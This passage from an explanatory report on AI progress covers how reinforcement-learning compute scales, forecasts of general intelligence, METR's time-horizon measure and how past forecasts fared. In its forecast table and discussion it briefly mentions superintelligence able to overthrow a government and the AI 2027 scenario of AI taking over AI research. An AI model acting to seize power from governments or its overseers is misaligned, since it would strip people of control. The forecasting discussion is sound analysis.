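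He thinks RL advanced quickly anyway because developers started with so little RL compute. If RL takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, as it did for R1-Zero, the first increases add little to total training compute.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.04 | – |
| 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 375% | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
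| 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the whole project's compute by a third, while the third raises it eightfold. For R1-Zero, a 10,000-fold increase would mean a billion GPU-hours. In Transformer's article, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A billion GPU-hours would have taken all of them 12 weeks, and a second 10,000-fold increase would have taken more than 2,000 years.

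Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reached a similar conclusion about the pace. OpenAI used at least ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. If such jumps continued every few months, RL would account for most of a leading training run within perhaps a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months.

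Ord and Epoch AI disagree more about the cost of using the models. Ord expects most further gains from reasoning models to require far more tokens per answer. An answer that costs one cent would cost a dollar if it needed 100 times as many tokens, and users would pay that every time. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is too little data on RL scaling to support Ord's ratio. The cost falls partly because developers can train a model on the successful results of long attempts, so that it later needs fewer tokens for the same task.

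Later releases have mostly supported Epoch AI on this point. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that Sol outperformed earlier models with fewer tokens and at a lower estimated cost, and Sam Altman called the GPT-6.2 models "very token-efficient", as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both claims come from the company selling the models. They also don't entirely refute Ord, because the most difficult tasks can become more expensive while older tasks become cheaper. An agent that works for weeks on an open problem uses an enormous number of tokens, even if each step is efficient.

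### After the first increases

Ord wrote his essays when pretraining seemed to have stalled. Its recovery in 2026 weakens his forecast, because a better base model can raise the limit on what RL achieves, but it doesn't contradict his view that RL would soon run out of increases that take little compute.

Developers have also moved to much longer RL runs. Microsoft built a system called Rocket for runs that last weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*. On 5,000 GPUs, a 60-day run would take 7.2 million GPU-hours, 72 times as many as Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Rocket has to recover from hardware failures without restarting the run. It also keeps the probabilities consistent between generating answers and updating the model, because small rounding differences accumulate over months.

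Microsoft is using Rocket on MAI Base 2, a base model with 3 trillion parameters, and says it doesn't train the model on answers from other companies' models. It reports that the model has overtaken Claude Opus 4.8 on a mix of public and private reasoning tests, and expects it to overtake GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as giving the base model's log-perplexity as 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, about the same as Sol's base model. So Microsoft started from a base model about as good as OpenAI's and says that months of RL are still producing gains. This would be good evidence that long runs are worthwhile, but Microsoft chose the tests and hasn't shown how much each additional week adds.

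Researchers outside the largest companies expect RL to keep improving models but disagree about what might limit it. In September 2026, Patel (2026) asked three of them, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, which technical obstacle would be the most likely reason if the world had no superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment without generalizing to the real world. He considers this unlikely because, he says, RL already produces some generalization in practice. This view of RL is more favorable than his earlier comparison with expert systems suggests.

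John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that people greet a new model as AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. Each model fixes some weaknesses but is still limited by others, such as poor judgement or an inability to check its own work, and nobody knows how many times this cycle will repeat. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, thinks the answer depends on how far today's combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

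Schulman's answer fits the scaling results well. More RL can bring a model close to the ceiling on the tasks its training rewards but still leave it weak on others. Further progress then has to come from new tasks, a better method or a better base model.

The rapid increases in RL compute in 2024 and 2025 look like a one-time gain, because developers could multiply their spending on RL by 100 only while it was small. RL compute looks likely to keep growing, but its growth now depends on the growth of total computing power, which has been fast. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but predicts that some of the causes of that growth will fade. If they do, further progress from RL will depend increasingly on research breakthroughs that raise its performance ceiling, which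 are harder to plan than GPU purchases.

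## Why forecasts of general intelligence differ

Forecasters disagree about how soon such breakthroughs will come. In November 2026, one group expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, while the median forecast for AGI from an expert panel surveyed that spring was 2050. The gap is partly due to people forecasting different events, but much of it remains when they forecast the same one.

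### The forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the earliest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company would choose such an AI over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in 2026 (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). The blogger Scott Alexander, who has helped the AI Futures Project with its blog, gives a much wider range of dates in *My AI Opinions*.

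| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
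| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | In two to three years |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
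| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general AI system", which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

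A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Christiano's 1 in 3 means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within a year. Both he and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a long pause could delay the event without proving them wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate for the chance of that was 80%. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. The panel and the Metaculus forecasters answered before the Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they might give earlier dates today.

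In April 2025, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. News reports in October 2026 that he had moved his forecast to 2034 repeated a story from January. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) carried it on 6 January, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) credits it to The Guardian. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, not for AGI or automated coding.

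As of January, AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group then moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November both thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

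### METR's time horizon

Many of these forecasts have drawn on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR collects human completion times for more than a hundred software tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

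chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and b to the agent's successes and failures. On a task of length h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks (1 ÷ 1.25) and 20% of 64-hour tasks (1 ÷ 5). It reaches 99% only when tasks take about 10 minutes or less. A 50% success rate may be enough for a company that tests every result, since it can throw away the failures, but a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers unsupervised would want a rate much better than 99%.

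These numbers resemble METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026. The model's time horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 4 hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon is a poor guide to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### From 16 hours to a year

A forecaster who assumes the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate can calculate when it will reach any given length. Starting from 16 hours, it takes about 3.4 doublings to reach a work-month of about 167 hours and about 7 to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. The table counts from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

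| 50% horizon | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| One work-year | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025. Progress since then has mostly been faster. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which is at least 1.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every 4.4 months. A forecast that requires 80% reliability would have to start from 4 hours, which adds two doublings and delays every date by 8 months if each doubling takes four months, or 14 if each takes seven.

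The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know which horizon would amount to general intelligence, or even to a complete replacement for programmers, who also have to decide what is worth building. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to replace programmers completely.

They also say that people strongly disagree about whether each doubling will require less additional computation and research than the last, and that the answer can change a forecast drastically. In a simplified version where the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work-year after 21 months, instead of 28 with steady doubling. It becomes infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many of these shrinking doublings fit into that time. It is hard to distinguish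 this curve from steady doubling using only a few years of noisy data.

Lifland and colleagues therefore came to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1. If an uplift of 1.5 grows to 2, the extra speed has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and the next doubling would bring the uplift to 3. They estimate how long each doubling takes and continue the trend until the uplift matches what an AI that replaces programmers would provide. This measure is closer to real work, but much of the evidence for it comes from companies' reports about themselves.

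### Real tasks inside AI companies

In November 2026 Ramez Naam argued that forecasts based on such benchmarks are badly wrong about real work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside the companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to derive an 80% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

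Benchmark trends suggest a much longer horizon than real tasks do. Naam uses a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the horizon, which gives estimates 33 times OpenAI's real-task horizon and 41 times Google's. Task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are over 100 times too long by this standard. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted.

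The gap arises partly because METR times generally skilled programmers, while somebody who knows the code may finish the same task up to 10 times as fast. A task that counts as 160 minutes on METR's scale might therefore count as 16 minutes inside OpenAI. That would still leave a factor of 3 or 4, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the results right or wrong.

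If the rest of the gap stayed constant, it would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 4 is two doublings, or 8 months at the faster pace. Even the full factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is a bigger problem for the forecasts, because the delay would then get longer every month.

That claim relies on only a few months of data from one company, and the tasks may have changed in that time. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder work, including work nobody would have delegated before. The success rate on tasks of a given length could then stay level even though the agents were getting better. Naam's adjustment accounts for impossible tasks but not for this shift to harder ones. OpenAI could settle the question by having new and old models attempt the same set of past tasks.

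Short real-task horizons are also compatible with faster research. An agent that reliably saves a researcher 15 minutes, many times a day, can speed up a project without ever working alone for a week. Short horizons are harder to reconcile with the imminent arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to do long tasks too. Naam's data is therefore a more serious problem for the AI Futures Project's forecast than for METR's finding about Anthropic. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

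### What the forecasters disagree about

Forecasts differ partly because they define general intelligence differently. The forecast dates for Metaculus's two questions are four years apart, largely because the question with the later date requires much more of the system, including physical work. The date also depends on whether the forecast is for when machines can do the work or for when the economy actually uses them to do it. Alexander estimates a 50% chance that AI will take at least ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them.

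Forecasts of harder events often don't have later dates, so differing definitions are unlikely to be the main reason forecasts differ. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano telling Patel there was a "reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median more than twenty years away for something less demanding. Christiano and the panel must disagree about how AI will develop.

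Forecasters disagree partly about how widely models' skills transfer. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, differed less about how fast benchmark scores would rise than about what the scores meant. If skills transfer widely, a model that passes most tests of office work should soon be able to do most office jobs; otherwise, it could pass the tests and still fail at the jobs. Alexander tentatively takes the first view. He thinks models are already clever enough for most knowledge work and are held back by problems such as confusion and hallucination, which seem to be shrinking, but says these may be hiding a deeper problem, such as the lack of lasting memory.

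Forecasts also depend on expectations about scaling. RL compute can no longer grow much faster than total computing power, and Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months until the end of 2027 and every 7 months after that, it would reach a work-year in about December 2028, compared with July without the slowdown. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore have little effect on forecasts of AGI by then, but it could add many years to a forecast for the 2030s.

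The disagreement that most affects forecasts is about how much AI will speed up the research that improves it. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If progress is twice as fast as before and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, the effect of AI is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

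They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
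| Continue the growth in the speedup from each additional point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods depend on information Anthropic provides about itself. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed to predict the new evidence. Keeping only the runs with a large speedup selects those in which AI accelerates research most easily, and these reach the milestone early. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that the modeling may contain errors but doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

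Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, by contrast, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If Imas and Garicano are right, the AI Futures Project is extrapolating a feedback effect that partly results from larger budgets.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the same event

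Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts with Patel on 27 November 2026. Both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they agreed more than he had expected.

Erdil said the main difference was how much each of them believed in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI research keeps speeding itself up without more computing power or much more data, apart from data that AI generates, and makes something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident of this, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

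Kokotajlo thinks that companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He accepts that today's models need too much data to learn, but expects this and other weaknesses to "melt away" once progress speeds up.

Even under the same definition, the two forecasters clearly still disagree about research feedback. Differences in how much transfer they expect seem to matter less. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who thought models could do only what their developers had trained them to do would be unlikely to predict this. The disagreement about scaling also changes, because Erdil asks how far better methods can take AI if computing power does not grow.

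This one disagreement can produce very different medians. Suppose two people agree that full automation will arrive before 2029 if there is a software-only singularity, and much later otherwise. The first person gives the singularity a 55% chance, so their median is before 2029. The second gives it a 20% chance, so their median is the year by which automation has a 37.5% chance of having arrived in the slower scenarios, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. That could easily be 2040, Erdil's actual median. The two medians would then be more than a decade apart, though both people think it quite possible that automation will arrive before 2029 and quite possible that it won't. Kokotajlo and Erdil said that the difference between their own probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case.

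### How past forecasts have turned out

The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what actually happened.

| Question | Earlier value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
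| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

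The forecasts were good for mathematics and machine-learning research and too low for cybersecurity and computer use. The error on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to the benchmark than to the forecasters. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved everything except these roughly 82 problems would score about 84%, unless it happened to satisfy the faulty tests.

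Revenue was the biggest surprise. The $4.7 billion total included an outdated figure for OpenAI, and the correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from there in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. Patel observed that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the skeptics predict. The revenue data don't fit that observation, at least if customers pay for usefulness.

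The survey doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what happens after that, and those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The small difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Some individual forecasts were too early. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and that people read too much into the prediction, but Mowshowitz calls the prediction clearly wrong in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026).

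Other forecasts were too late or were revised at the wrong time. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, concluded early in 2026 that AI progress was in a slump. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Wiblin later admitted his mistake and identified Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakthrough. The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecast in December 2025 and says the speedup in November 2026 was far larger than it had expected.

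*AI 2027*, the group's original scenario, has a mixed record. In April 2025, Alexander reported in *AI Futures* that OpenAI's newest models matched the faster time-horizon curve the group had predicted, rather than METR's seven-month trend. The research speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI is five months ahead of the scenario, so its forecast of how much AI would help with research was right or even too cautious. But by Naam's measure, the real tasks it expected AI to complete without help are more than 100 times too long.

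Anthropic's forecast date for "powerful AI", meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, is close. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected such a system in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which was skeptical of the forecast. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is strong evidence of that ability in mathematics, but there is no comparable evidence for most other disciplines.

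In 2011, six years before the transformer was published, Shane Legg wrote that his mean estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was still 2028. In 2023, he told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.
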